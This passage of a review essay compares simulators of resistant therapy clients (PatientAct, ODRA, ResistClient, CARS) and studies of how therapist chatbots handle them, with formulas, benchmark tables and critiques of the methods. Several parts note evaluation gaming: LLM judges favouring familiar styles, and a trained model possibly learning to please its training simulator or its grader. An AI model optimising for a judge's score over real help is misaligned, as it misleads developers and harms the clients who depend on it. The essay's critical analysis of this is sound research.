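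Relying on GPT-5.4 as a judge would have led the developers to choose a worse simulator. The model rated the version without reaction and behaviour steps higher than the complete one on all five qualities, while people rated that version lower on all five. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ranged from only 0.09 to 0.37 across the qualities. They disagreed even though the model's instructions listed signs of an artificial client, such as accepting every reframe with only token hesitation.

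The human raters agreed with each other only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.41 and 0.53, where 1 is perfect), which limits how closely any judge could match them. But this moderate agreement doesn't explain why the judge ranked the two versions in the opposite order from the raters. Sabour and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 rates text higher when it is close to the default style of its own model family. That may be part of the reason, although in the Patient-Ψ study Llama 3 made a similar mistake about text from GPT-4, which belongs to a different family.

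The main gap in this evaluation is that it tested the clients with only one therapist, who was instructed to follow the client's lead, respect any resistance and avoid techniques. The ratings therefore show that PatientAct's resistance is convincing when the therapist behaves well, but not that the client resists more when the therapist behaves badly, which is the point of tracking trust. A better test would pair the same client with a gentle therapist and with a pushy one and compare the two sessions, much as PatientHub did with Patient-Ψ.

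### ODRA: resistance as a number

Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *ODRA*, describe a system with a different purpose, which is to generate complete CBT sessions for training therapist chatbots. One language model plays the therapist and another the client. The client has a resistance value, r, between 0 (completely cooperative) and 1 (highly resistant), and the software updates it after each message from the therapist:

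r(next) = r + shift − 0.15 × (r − baseline)

The shift is the client model's estimate of how much the therapist's last message changed its resistance. It can't go below −0.10 or above +0.15, so a single message can raise resistance more than it can lower it. The baseline is the client's usual level of resistance. The last term moves r 15% of the way back to that level at every update.

The value of r determines which instructions the client model receives. Up to 0.33, the client has a positive attitude and accepts the therapist's questions and tasks. From 0.33 to 0.66, the client is neutral, meaning hesitant. Above 0.66, the client is negative and rejects what the therapist proposes. Clients start in the middle of their range, so a negative client starts at 0.83.

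The client model then picks one of five actions at random: acceptance, hesitation, mild rejection, rejection or ending the session. The odds combine the usual pattern for the band with the model's assessment of the conversation. Because the choice is random, two clients with the same r don't always act the same way.

### How quickly does an ODRA client soften?

The most helpful therapist the formula allows produces a shift of −0.10 at every update. A negative client starts at the baseline of 0.83, so nothing pulls r back at the first update, and it falls to 0.73. At the second, r is 0.10 below the baseline, so the pull is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 and the new value is 0.73 − 0.10 + 0.015 = 0.645, which is already outside the negative band. Progress then slows because the pull gets stronger as r falls.

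| Update | r | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.83 | Negative |
| 1 | 0.73 | Negative |
| 2 | 0.645 | Neutral |
| 3 | 0.573 | Neutral |
| 4 | 0.511 | Neutral |
| 5 | 0.459 | Neutral |
| 6 | 0.415 | Neutral |
| 7 | 0.377 | Neutral |
| 8 | 0.345 | Neutral |
| 9 | 0.318 | Positive |

However long the session lasts, r can't get below about 0.163, where the pull equals the largest possible improvement.

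This pace is plausible if r stands only for friction with the therapist. Patterson and Forgatch found that support has an immediate effect, so two very good replies could reasonably turn a dismissive client into a hesitant one. But two replies seem far too few if r also covers how strongly the client believes that therapy is pointless or that change is impossible. ODRA uses one number for both, so it can't separate friction from reluctance to change.

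ODRA's sessions average about 64 messages, half of them from the therapist, so nine perfect replies would take up less than a third of the therapist's messages. That is still a demanding standard, and most therapists would fall short of it. To bring a negative client into the positive band at all, a therapist has to keep the average shift below −0.075, three quarters of the maximum, because a weaker average shift leaves r above 0.33 indefinitely.

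The client's behaviour after the therapist stops helping is harder to believe. If the therapist gives nine perfect replies and then a series of neutral ones, each with a shift of zero, the pull towards the baseline puts the client back in the negative band after seven updates. The client behaves as if only the last few replies counted, whereas people presumably remember for longer that someone has treated them well. In PatientAct, by contrast, trust stays where it is until the therapist does something to change it.

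Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues base the shape of the formula on general psychology, citing research that shows bad experiences affect people more than good ones and the idea that emotions tend to return to a resting level. They chose the numbers by trying a few settings and asking GPT-4o to score the therapist's skill. A setting could therefore be chosen because it made the client easier to treat, even if it didn't make the client more realistic.

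The scores suggest that this happened. Two settings scored clearly worse than the rest, at about 4 out of 6 for guided discovery (helping clients reach their own conclusions), against 5.08 for the chosen setting. One allowed smaller shifts, and the other used a stronger pull. In both, a negative client's resistance could never fall below about 0.50, so even a perfect therapist couldn't make the client cooperative.

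The shift also rests on a questionable idea of what reduces resistance. The prompt has the client model judge how far the last message helped with the client's problem and matched the reason for seeking help, but not whether the therapist listened or pushed. A therapist who gives advice early might therefore lower r, although Patterson and Forgatch found that teaching clients made noncompliance more likely. In one session, the client no longer enjoys comic books, and the therapist asks her to notice for a minute whether the conversation still feels circular. She dismisses this as more talk about talking, and the model's explanation is that the request offers no practical way to find a comic she would like. But r rises only from 0.9404 to 0.9431, because the pull towards the baseline cancels most of the 0.02 shift.

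### How convincing are ODRA's clients?

Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues compared ODRA with other systems that generate therapy conversations. They used GPT-4o to score, out of 2, how well each client's behaviour matched its intended attitude. ODRA scored 1.96. CACTUS, which writes a whole session in one go, scored 0.70. MAGneT, which uses separate models for therapist and client, scored 1.19, and MIRROR, which gives clients a fixed type of resistance, scored 1.01. ODRA scored 1.18 without its resistance mechanism, so the mechanism affects what the clients say.

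However, the comparison is easier for ODRA, because when one of its clients softens, r falls and the judge compares the later part of the session with the new attitude. A CACTUS client who softens still has to match the original label. The same judge gave ODRA, MIRROR and the version without resistance a perfect 2.00 for realism, so its realism scores don't distinguish between them.

The expert rankings are more informative. Three licensed psychologists ranked sessions from ODRA, MAGneT and CACTUS without knowing which was which. ODRA's average rank was 1.08 for whether the client behaved like a real person, where 1 is best, compared with 2.10 for MAGneT and 2.82 for CACTUS. Its average rank was 1.25 for whether the client agreed too readily, which was still the best of the three but ODRA's weakest result in the evaluation. Ranks are only relative, so ODRA's clients could still be far from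 realistic. The psychologists also didn't rank MIRROR, the only competing method designed around resistance.

It isn't clear that ODRA's clients express small differences in r. Their instructions distinguish, for example, between a client at 0.70, who rejects the therapist's suggestion, and one at 0.95, who may be hostile or sarcastic. Removing these finer instructions only lowered the combined score for attitude, relevance and realism from 1.95 to 1.94. But the judge checked for the three broad attitudes, so it could easily have missed a loss of finer detail.

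### ResistClient: learning when to resist

PatientAct and ODRA control an existing model with prompts and stored values. Liu and colleagues trained the model itself, because they think prompts alone make clients only superficially difficult. They started with 1,849 sessions from a collection of Chinese counselling conversations, in which clients rarely resisted. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, to summarise each client's history and then find counsellor messages likely to provoke that client, such as direct advice to someone with a strong need for control.

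Where it found one, DeepSeek rewrote the client's reply as resistance and adjusted up to three further turns so that the conversation still made sense. It also labelled each client reply with a reaction type and a motive. In the end, 1,761 of the sessions contained resistance. Four counsellors checked samples and at first considered only 53% of the client summaries complete and accurate. Better instructions raised this to 82%.

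Rewriting only a few turns of each session may teach the model that resistance passes whether or not the counsellor handles it well. After those turns, the conversation returns to the original, in which the client was cooperative. DeepSeek had to explain how the counsellor's reply had eased the resistance, but it could produce an explanation for almost any reply.

Training had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. Qwen3-8B was given a client's profile, the conversation so far and the counsellor's latest message, and learned to predict the type of reaction, the client's reply and the reason for it.

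The second stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. For each counsellor message, the fine-tuned model wrote three candidate replies. Before each one, it reasoned about how the client's history might lead to resistance, then about the client's current feelings, and then chose a type of reaction. The four counsellors scored each of these three steps and the reply from 0 to 5. They also scored consistency, meaning whether the reply matched the chosen reaction. If the model chose to have Ruth change the subject but then wrote an angry reply, it would score low on consistency.

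The training method, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then added the consistency score to the scores for both the decision and the reply, and compared each result with the average for the group of candidates. The credit for each step also depended on the steps after it, so a good reading of the client's mood received less credit if it led to a poor reply.

### How well does ResistClient choose its moments?

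In Liu and colleagues' test with 100 fixed conversations, ResistClient timed its resistance better than the untrained Qwen3-8B. The test also included larger models and a version with fine-tuning only. In the table, precision is the percentage of a model's resistant replies that were appropriate, and recall is the percentage of the time that the model resisted when resistance was called for. F1 combines the two.

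| Model playing the client | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 36.5 | 48.5 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompt only | 52.9 | 57.6 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.1, prompt only | 59.3 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 63.5 | 73.9 | 68.3 |
| ResistClient (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 70.4 | 79.0 | 74.4 |

Fine-tuning raised F1 by 27 points, and reinforcement learning added six. A small trained model also beat the far larger GPT-5.1, although developers can now prompt much stronger models.

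These scores depend on reference labels from Liu and colleagues' own rewritten data, so a high score means that a model resists where DeepSeek put resistance. ResistClient had trained on DeepSeek's choices, possibly including some of the test conversations. Although DeepSeek had written the resistance, it matched the reference labels with an F1 of only 55 when it played the client. A client could evidently resist at many reasonable points, and the labels record only one selection of them.

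The counsellors' direct ratings depend less on those labels. They gave ResistClient 1.58 out of 2 for resisting at sensible moments, compared with 1.35 for GPT-5.1 and 1.04 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. The order is the same, but ResistClient's lead over GPT-5.1 looks smaller. The two scored almost the same for the quality of their reasoning, at 2.61 and 2.52 out of 3. But these ratings also came from the counsellors whose scores were used to train ResistClient.

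In a sample session, the client responds to the counsellor as intended. She is exhausted by work and family duties, and talks openly until the counsellor suggests asking others for help. She replies that the counsellor may not understand her situation, because she grew up believing she had to be strong. When the counsellor argues that strength includes knowing when to seek support, she becomes more distressed. She opens up again after the counsellor praises how responsibly she has coped, but changes the subject when the counsellor proposes confronting the people who cause her stress. Once the counsellor drops that idea, she says being with her daughter helps.

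This conversation is only one example, but ResistClient also resisted some therapist chatbots more often than others, which suggests that its behaviour depends on what the therapist says. The disadvantage is that ResistClient has no rule for its responses that people can inspect or adjust, whereas PatientAct has trust levels and ODRA has a formula.

### Can the client agree aloud and stay unconvinced?

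Superficial agreement is a good test of these designs, because the client has to say something that differs from its hidden state. Suppose the therapist tells Ruth that eleven comments may mean her manager took the report seriously. She replies, "Yes, that makes sense, thank you," but is still as sure as before that she will lose her job.

PatientAct comes closest to passing. One of its seven forms of resistance is agreeing with everything the therapist says without engaging. The software stores trust separately from the conversation, so Ruth can say yes while her trust stays at 2.5, or falls because the therapist reframed her thought too soon, and the memory of the teacher stays locked. The model also gets its instruction just before it writes the reply, so Ruth is less likely to become sincere by mistake than if the model had got the instruction only at the start, as in Patient-Ψ.

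However, the model that updates trust reads the whole conversation, including Ruth's "that makes sense", and might treat her agreement as a sign that the therapist did well. More importantly, PatientAct records whether Ruth trusts the therapist but not how strongly she believes she will be fired. That belief is fixed text in her profile, so even excellent therapy doesn't change it. Someone reading the stored values could tell that Ruth is still guarded, but not whether she has changed her mind.

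ODRA mostly fails the test because it is meant to make the client's words match r. When r is 0.83, the instructions tell the client to reject the therapist's line and not to accept it too easily. The random choice of action might occasionally produce acceptance, but ODRA defines acceptance as open collaboration, so the client would have conflicting instructions rather than a reason to pretend.

The therapist's side of ODRA relies on the same assumption. The therapist model estimates r from what the client says. Its prompt includes an example of a client who agrees to try something and adds that the therapist will know better. The example puts this client's resistance at 0.2, although such deference could easily be people-pleasing. The therapist model identified the right attitude 80% of the time with ODRA's own clients because they show their resistance openly. It would probably do much worse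 with Ruth.

ResistClient can produce both a patient's insincere agreement and the reasoning that explains it. For example, the reasoning might cite Ruth's dread of conflict and select compliant resistance before she says that the idea makes sense. But ResistClient stores no value that carries her disbelief into the next turn. It has to infer her state again from her profile and a conversation in which she has just agreed. After several such replies, it could easily infer that she has been persuaded.

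To pass the test fully, a simulator would need a separate record of how strongly the client holds the belief, perhaps on the same 0-to-100 scale that CBT therapists use. Ruth's rating might start at 85 and stay there, however many polite replies she gets, until the therapist helps her examine the evidence herself. Trust or resistance would then determine how honestly she reports the rating, so she might tell the therapist 40 when her trust is low and 85 when it is high. None of the three designs stores such a rating, although adding one to PatientAct or ODRA would probably be fairly simple. Deciding what should make it fall, and by how much, would be harder.

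## How do therapist chatbots handle resistant clients?

Therapist chatbots often meet resistance from simulated clients designed to resist, but some chatbots meet much more of it than others. It is less clear whether conversations with less resistance reflect good therapy or a chatbot that avoids anything difficult. Much of the evidence comes from *When Clients Stop Following*, in which Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models and concluded that general-purpose chatbots such as GPT-5.4 mostly avoid what is difficult.

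Some simulated clients show a form of compliance bias called "counselor-following", in which they object for a few turns and then go along with whatever the therapist proposes. A chatbot talking to such a client appears to be making progress and can earn high marks for warmth and fluency without having to change its approach. Simulated clients in PSI-Bench improve rapidly, which supports this description.

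### How a CARS client decides to resist

To avoid counselor-following, Qin and colleagues built CARS, a simulator whose clients resist because of their beliefs about therapy. Each client starts from one of the 106 cognitive models in Patient-Ψ. GPT-5.4 expands this into a full persona, then writes a second cognitive model that covers only the therapy session. This second model records what the client expects when the therapist sets an agenda, agrees on goals, examines a thought, assigns homework or tries to build trust. The profile also lists the therapist styles the client likes and dislikes.

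Suppose the therapist suggests that Ruth, who hasn't opened her report since it came back, read one of her manager's comments this week. Her session model might contain the assumption "if I do the homework badly, the therapist will see that I'm incompetent". The language model playing Ruth then reasons in a fixed order:

1. **Whether to resist.** The topic is homework, which matches an entry in her session model, so the belief becomes active. If the therapist had asked about something that matched no entry, Ruth would have cooperated by default.
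2. **Why.** The model checks whether the therapist's words confirm the belief. "It's only five minutes' work, so I'll expect to hear how it went" suggests that the therapist will judge her, which gives Ruth a reason to protect herself. "If you don't open it, we'll learn what stopped you" contradicts the belief, and the model then leaves it out of the rest of its reasoning.
3. **How.** The model updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and sets a goal, such as getting out of the task. It then writes at most two sentences, imitating sample sentences for that emotion. If the score gets extremely low, the client ends the session.

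This gives the resistance a reason that a developer can inspect, and makes it depend on what the therapist says. But one rule is doubtful. Under the instructions, a client's belief no longer drives the reply when the therapist acts against it, which includes educating and explaining as well as challenging. So a therapist who explains why homework is useful will tend to get cooperation. Patterson and Forgatch's finding about teaching real clients suggests the opposite.

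Four CBT experts rated 120 CARS conversations on scales from 1 to 5. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the client, as in the main test, they gave its replies 3.87 for matching the intended type of resistance and 3.96 for timing and intensity. They also agreed with 81% of the model's predictions about whether the client's emotion would rise, fall or stay the same. These results are respectable, but the experts didn't rate a rival simulator, so it isn't clear that CARS clients are more convincing than those of PatientAct or ResistClient.

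### Nineteen models, two kinds of client

Qin and colleagues tested four general-purpose models: GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also tested eleven models that other groups had trained for counselling and four versions of their own system, STREAMS. Each model talked to the same 30 CARS clients and to cooperative clients from Patient-Ψ. DeepSeek-V3.2 played every client and served as the LLM judge.

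The table shows ten of the 19. The CBT score is the judge's rating on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, where higher is better.

| Therapist model | Resistant turns, cooperative clients | Resistant turns, CARS clients | CBT score, cooperative clients | CBT score, CARS clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 26% | 8.52 | 9.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 43% | 7.13 | 8.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11% | 8% | 7.62 | 8.60 |
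| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 52% | 7.44 | 7.86 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 12% | 23% | 7.06 | 5.39 |
| CAMEL | 18% | 43% | 6.20 | 4.70 |
| MeChat | 39% | 67% | 3.22 | 1.94 |
| STREAMS-SFT | 7% | 28% | 9.39 | 7.37 |
| STREAMS-RL | 7% | 23% | 9.28 | 7.87 |
| STREAMS-RG | 3% | 19% | 9.75 | 8.94 |

On average, CARS clients resisted in 45% of their turns with the eleven specialised models, 32% with the general-purpose models and 23% with STREAMS. Results varied widely among the general-purpose models. Clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but in only 57% with DeepSeek and 48% with MiniMax. Qin and colleagues write that clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns with the general-purpose models, which is inconsistent with their own figures for DeepSeek and MiniMax.

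Two features of the design make it harder to compare resistant and cooperative clients. The clients came from different simulators, so they differed in more than resistance. A language model also cut each conversation at the point it classified as the natural end, which for CARS clients included the point where the conversation began going in circles. A chatbot that stayed stuck for twenty turns is therefore not fully penalized for it.

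Qin and colleagues' table gives each score for CARS clients, followed in brackets by the cooperative score minus the resistant one. The cooperative CBT scores can therefore be calculated by adding the bracket to the printed score. GPT-5.4's entry, 9.33 (−0.81), means that it scored 8.52 with cooperative clients and higher with resistant ones. The order of subtraction isn't obvious from the table, but the depression scores confirm it. CPsyCounX has a depression score of 1.00 (+2.19), and the opposite order would make its cooperative score −1.19, on a scale that has no negative values. The scores that the table underlines as the best with cooperative clients are also the highest only if the bracket is added.

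On this reading of the brackets, the judge rated all four general-purpose models as better CBT therapists when the client resisted. Ten of the eleven specialised models and every version of STREAMS scored lower when the client resisted. Qin and colleagues describe STREAMS as more robust to resistance than the specialised models, but its score fell further on this scale, by an average of 1.17 points compared with 0.83 for the specialised models.

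### Do general-purpose chatbots avoid resistance?

It is odd for a therapist's technique to improve when the client becomes difficult. Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the strategies the models chose. General-purpose models mostly reassured cooperative clients and reflected their feelings. With resistant clients, they turned to psychoeducation (explaining how a problem or treatment works), clarification, and questions about the client's experience. The researchers think these are safe choices that keep the conversation pleasant and away from painful material, and that an LLM judge scores the pleasantness as skill.

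The best example is a client who works in a laboratory and can't finish a piece of writing. The client tells GPT-5.4 that "good" is hard to define, like a target that keeps moving. GPT-5.4 elaborates on the image at some length, and the client responds with another abstraction. Only 7% of this client's turns contained resistance. STREAMS-RL instead asks the same client to rate how much a thought has led them to put off work. The client asks whether they have to use numbers, saying these are too much like the laboratory's output metrics. STREAMS-RL drops the rating and asks about the past week, and the client describes sitting in front of the unfinished conclusion while a colleague published another paper.

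This client intellectualises, and GPT-5.4 responded in kind. STREAMS-RL caused some friction by asking a formulaic question, but then backed off and drew out something concrete. If most of the conversations were like these two, the charge of avoidance would be fair. Counts of the different people, places and events that a therapist mentions show a similar pattern. The average was between 9 and 16 in three collections of real counselling, and below 5 in five synthetic collections. STREAMS was towards the high end, and general-purpose models were in the middle. However, the count gives trivial and important details equal weight.

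The rest of Qin and colleagues' case is weaker. They call GPT-5.4's 26% rate of client resistance low and STREAMS-RL's 23% rate moderate, even though 23% is lower. They count questions about the client's experience as avoidance when general-purpose models ask them, but as part of a balanced approach when STREAMS does. Their own list of strategies also recommends psychoeducation for clients who resist taking part in therapy.

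Another possible reason is the doubtful rule in CARS. If explaining something removes the belief behind the resistance, a chatbot that explains a lot will meet little resistance, whether or not explaining is good therapy. Results from Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues suggest that the simulator matters a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the therapist in their ODRA sessions, where clients follow a stored resistance value. Judging from the published spread, it scored about 6 out of 6 for CBT strategy with clients who began with a positive attitude, and about 2 with those who began with a negative one. The same model therefore looked better with resistant clients in CARS and far worse with them in ODRA. The instructions and the judge also differed, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference.

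### Measuring whether the therapist responds

Because Qin and colleagues distrust LLM judges, they propose a measure that needs no judge. It is called entropy-weighted time-step mutual information, or EWTS-MI, and it scores how closely a therapist's replies depend on what the client has just done, giving most weight to the client's least predictable turns:

EWTS-MI = sum of (weight × link) ÷ sum of weights

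- **Weight** = −log₂ of the probability of the client's turn. A turn with a probability of one half has a weight of 1, and one with a probability of one eighth has a weight of 3.
- **Link** = log₂ of how many times more likely the therapist's reply is after this kind of turn than in general. If it is no more likely, the link is 0.

Suppose a client cooperates in seven of eight turns and changes the subject in one. The therapist asks a question after each cooperative turn and steers the client back after the change of subject. The change of subject has a weight of 3. The therapist is eight times as likely to steer the client back after that turn as in general, so the link between the turn and the response is also 3. Each cooperative turn has a weight and a link of only 0.19. The weighted average is 2.13, while the ordinary average, which is the standard mutual information, is 0.54. The weighting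 keeps the many cooperative turns from obscuring how the therapist responded to the change of subject.

But the score would still be 2.13 if the therapist had responded to the change of subject by insulting the client. EWTS-MI gives higher scores to replies that vary consistently with the client's behaviour, but does not measure whether they help.

GPT-5.4 scored highest with CARS clients (1.15), followed by STREAMS-RL (0.79). Qin and colleagues interpret STREAMS-RL's score as evidence of genuine responsiveness, but argue that GPT-5.4 used its responsiveness to defuse resistance without engaging with it. They may be right, but the measure doesn't support this distinction, which they base on the models' strategies and on two nearly identical rates of client resistance. If a measure's designers think its top scorer is failing, the measure can't rank therapist chatbots on its own.

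The scores with cooperative clients make the argument even harder to support. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.47 with cooperative clients to 1.15 with resistant ones, while STREAMS-RL's fell from 1.30 to 0.79. Taken at face value, GPT-5.4 adapted more when clients resisted, and STREAMS-RL, which was trained on resistance, adapted less. With CARS clients, the highest score was about four times the lowest on both EWTS-MI and standard mutual information, although Qin and colleagues say that only EWTS-MI separates the models clearly.

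### What the human raters saw

Four licensed CBT practitioners read 30 conversations from each of six models and rated them from 1 to 5. STREAMS-RG did best, with 4.31 for its choice of strategies, 4.28 for staying on the core issue and 4.05 for making progress after resistance. STREAMS-RL was close behind on the first two but scored only 3.51 for progress. Qin and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made it apply its strategies too rigidly.

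The six models were the four versions of STREAMS and two specialised models, SoulChat2.0 and Graph2Counsel. The judge also put STREAMS-RG well above SoulChat2.0 and Graph2Counsel for CBT skill, so it largely agreed with the practitioners on the models that both assessed. The practitioners didn't rate GPT-5.4 or any other general-purpose model, so their ratings can't show that the judge overrated those models. Qin and colleagues nevertheless say that the ratings directly contradict the judge's ranking.

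The system practitioners liked best, STREAMS-RG, relies on GPT-5.4 to write its replies. STREAMS divides the therapist into two models. A very small model, the Thinker, picks one of 15 strategies, such as eliciting an automatic thought or redirecting the client, and a second model, the Presenter, writes the reply. In STREAMS-RG the Presenter is GPT-5.4. The result suggests that GPT-5.4 can carry out a good strategy with a resistant client when another model chooses the strategy. Practitioners did not rate GPT-5.4 on its own, so it is unclear whether it needs the Thinker.

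### Eight chatbots against ResistClient

In a smaller test that Liu and colleagues published in April 2026, four counsellors rated eight general-purpose models. Each model talked to ResistClient, which played 100 different client profiles. All eight had instructions to look for signs of resistance and to respond by slowing down, validating the client's feelings or changing approach. The counsellors scored the conversations from 0 to 3 for strategy, for progress after resistance, and for drift, meaning repetition, stock phrases or losing track of the client's concern.

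| Therapist model | Resistant turns | Average session length in turns | Strategy | Drift (lower is better) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche-R1 | 38.3% | 21.7 | 2.08 | 1.48 | 1.98 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 39.2% | 17.9 | 2.14 | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4% | 18.4 | 1.93 | 1.67 | 2.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 15.2 | 2.04 | 1.58 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.8% | 21.5 | 1.82 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
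| GLM-4.6 | 44.5% | 24.4 | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| MindChat | 48.8% | 32.8 | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| MeChat | 51.9% | 43.2 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 1.68 |

Specialised training made no consistent difference. Specialised counselling models had both the best scores for strategy (Psyche-R1 and SoulChat2.0) and the worst (MindChat and MeChat). On average, specialised models scored almost the same for strategy as general-purpose ones (1.89 and 1.92, respectively).

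GPT-5.1 is an older model than GPT-5.4, but its ratings are the closest either study comes to a human judgment on the charge of avoidance. A chatbot that soothed its clients without moving the therapy forward should score badly for progress and drift. GPT-5.1's score was among the best for drift and in the upper half for progress, and DeepSeek-V3.2 tied for the best progress score. However, no model did really well, as the best progress score was about two out of three.

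ResistClient resisted in 38% of turns even when Liu and colleagues replayed fixed counsellor lines, so a resistance rate of about 40% is weaker evidence about these chatbots than it seems. Much of that rate probably comes from the simulator, and even a perfect therapist might not get far below it. MeChat's 52% is a clearer sign of a therapist provoking its client. Three of the models also talked to CARS clients, who resisted least with SoulChat2.0, more with DeepSeek-V3.2 and most with MeChat, the same order as with ResistClient. SoulChat2.0 had one advantage, because Liu and colleagues had used it as the counsellor in the conversations ResistClient learned from during reinforcement learning.

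Session length is hard to interpret. As in Liu and colleagues' comparison of simulators, a session could end because the client was satisfied, because the client wanted to stop, or because it reached the 50-turn limit. GPT-5.1's short sessions could therefore mean that it helped quickly or that its clients gave up on it. MeChat's average of 43 turns is easier to interpret, because its sessions must often have reached the limit or come close.

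Newer general-purpose models have since replaced the ones in both tests, and they may choose their strategies differently.

### Does training on resistant clients help?

STREAMS learned to handle resistance in two stages. First, both its parts trained on 2,000 conversations that GPT-5.4 wrote based on about 80 examples of resistance from Judith Beck's CBT manual, which produced STREAMS-SFT. Then the Thinker practised on CARS clients with reinforcement learning, which produced STREAMS-RL. The second stage reduced client resistance from 28% to 23% of turns and raised the CBT score from 7.37 to 7.87.

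The Thinker may mainly have learned to please CARS clients, because Qin and colleagues trained and tested it on the same simulator. It also receives the client's emotion score, which no human therapist can see and which the rival chatbots presumably had to infer from the conversation. The rewards are questionable too. The Thinker received up to 1 point for raising the client's emotion score, 0.5 for moving on to the next stage of the session, and 2.5 for moving on while that score was above 70. The largest reward was therefore for keeping the client content while working through the agenda, which isn't far from what Qin and colleagues criticise in GPT-5.4. They also didn't train a version of STREAMS on cooperative clients only, so we can't tell from their study what the resistant ones contributed.

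Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues made that comparison by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on therapy dialogues from several sources, including ODRA sessions with the client's resistance mechanism on and sessions with it off. GPT-4o scored six therapy skills from 0 to 6. The table shows the average score across the six skills when DeepSeek played the client.

| Training dialogues | Cooperative clients | Resistant clients |
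|---|---|---|
| ODRA with resistance | – | 4.22 |
| ODRA without resistance | 5.31 | 4.12 |
| MIRROR | 4.49 | 3.97 |
| SQPsych | 4.21 | 3.60 |

The reported gains of 26.20% with cooperative clients and 17.02% with resistant ones match the lead over SQPsych, the best rival source that uses text alone. The gains over MIRROR, a stronger rival that also uses images, are about 18% and 6%. The lead over SQPsych was only about 12% when a GPT model played the cooperative client.

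The 26.20% comes from the model trained on dialogues without resistance, so it is evidence for ODRA's CBT structure, not for training on resistance. The effect of training on resistance is the difference between the first two rows, 4.22 against 4.12, or about 2.4%. This difference may well be real, since it appears in all six skills, but it is small compared with the 1.2 points that the model trained without resistance lost when its clients became resistant. The published comparison leaves the top left cell empty, so it doesn't show whether learning from resistant clients makes a chatbot worse with cooperative ones.

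A simple instruction may do as much as this training. The therapist in ODRA checks each client message for behaviour that interferes with therapy. If it finds any, it pauses the CBT plan for one reply to address it. When Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues removed the check, the therapist's scores for guided discovery, focus, strategy and understanding fell by 0.22 to 0.45. That therapist was DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, so the effects of the check and the training aren't strictly comparable, but a developer could try the check without training anything.

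### Scoring the reply itself

Resistance rates and session scores only show indirectly how a chatbot answered a client who was resisting. A more direct approach is to grade each reply, as Li and colleagues did in their work on feedback for counsellors. Their scheme has four qualities, each absent, weak or strong:

- **Respect for autonomy:** the reply leaves the decision to the client.
- **Stance alignment:** it works from the client's point of view instead of opposing it.
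- **Emotional resonance:** it puts into words a feeling the client has only implied.
- **Conversational orientation:** it opens a way forward.

The scheme can distinguish accepting a client's position from avoiding her resistance, which the argument about GPT-5.4 treats as the same thing. Suppose Ruth has just said, "Yes, but the review was before the new director came." One therapist replies, "That must be exhausting, never knowing where you stand." This is warm and takes her side, but doesn't move the conversation forward. Another says, "So the review doesn't settle it for you. If he did want you gone, what would that say about you?" This reply also accepts her position, but it leads towards her belief that she is incompetent. A chatbot that avoids resistance should score well for resonance and alignment and badly for orientation.

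Li and colleagues applied the scheme to human counsellors. Five experienced counsellors graded 3,836 replies that licensed practitioners had written in response to client resistance in Chinese text counselling. Only 12% of the replies were strong on orientation and 7% on emotional resonance, while 41% had no orientation at all. Human counsellors, too, often fail to move resistant clients forward in text, so a fair test of a therapist chatbot would grade both on the same scale.

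General-purpose models applied the scheme poorly without training. On conversational orientation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 45% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always answered "weak". Both are old models, but the result supports Qin and colleagues' suspicion that an LLM judge can miss whether a conversation is making progress. After training on the graded replies, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 78% on orientation. Its F1 scores for the four qualities were between 77% and 81%, compared with 45% to 59% for the best general-purpose model on each. Training it on the experts' written reasons as well as their grades accounted for at least four of those points.

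The same model gave the counsellors feedback and graded the improvement in their answers. They answered ten resistant messages, then revised their answers while looking at the model's scores and explanations, so they knew what it scored highly. A developer who used the model to train a therapist chatbot would have the same problem, and would need people to check whether the chatbot had become better with resistant clients or only better at scoring well.

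### Which styles cause the most trouble?

The published results hardly separate one resistance style from another. Qin and colleagues come closest, breaking down how CARS clients responded to each group of models. With specialised models, clients argued and belittled more (roughly the hostile style) and denied and disagreed more (which includes yes-but arguing). Qin and colleagues suggest that these models escalate resistance by treating it as a cue to confront the client. General-purpose models kept most clients cooperative, and clients responded to STREAMS with some mild avoidance and denial.

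This breakdown shows what kind of resistance each group of models provoked, but not how well a model copes with a client who is hostile from the start, because CARS doesn't assign its clients a style. Liu and colleagues' ResistClient chooses a type of resistance before each reply, but they report only the total for each chatbot.

The quieter styles are the least covered. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that CARS may not represent passive withdrawal and that their resistance rate captures only explicit resistance. CARS clients are also instructed to say just "I understand" or "Okay" when a detailed answer isn't called for. If Ruth said "Okay" to every suggestion but believed none of them, her replies would probably count as cooperation and make the chatbot's results look better. In the ResistClient test, the session could have ended as a success the first time she clearly accepted a suggestion.

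## Can chatbots detect superficial agreement?

Nobody has shown that a chatbot can tell superficial agreement from real agreement in a live conversation. Models can label superficial agreement in short written scenes, but those scenes have to include a clue, and a client who says "yes, that makes sense" may give none. Therapists also have trouble telling the two apart, and research on what clients keep from them helps explain why.

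### What clients keep from their therapists

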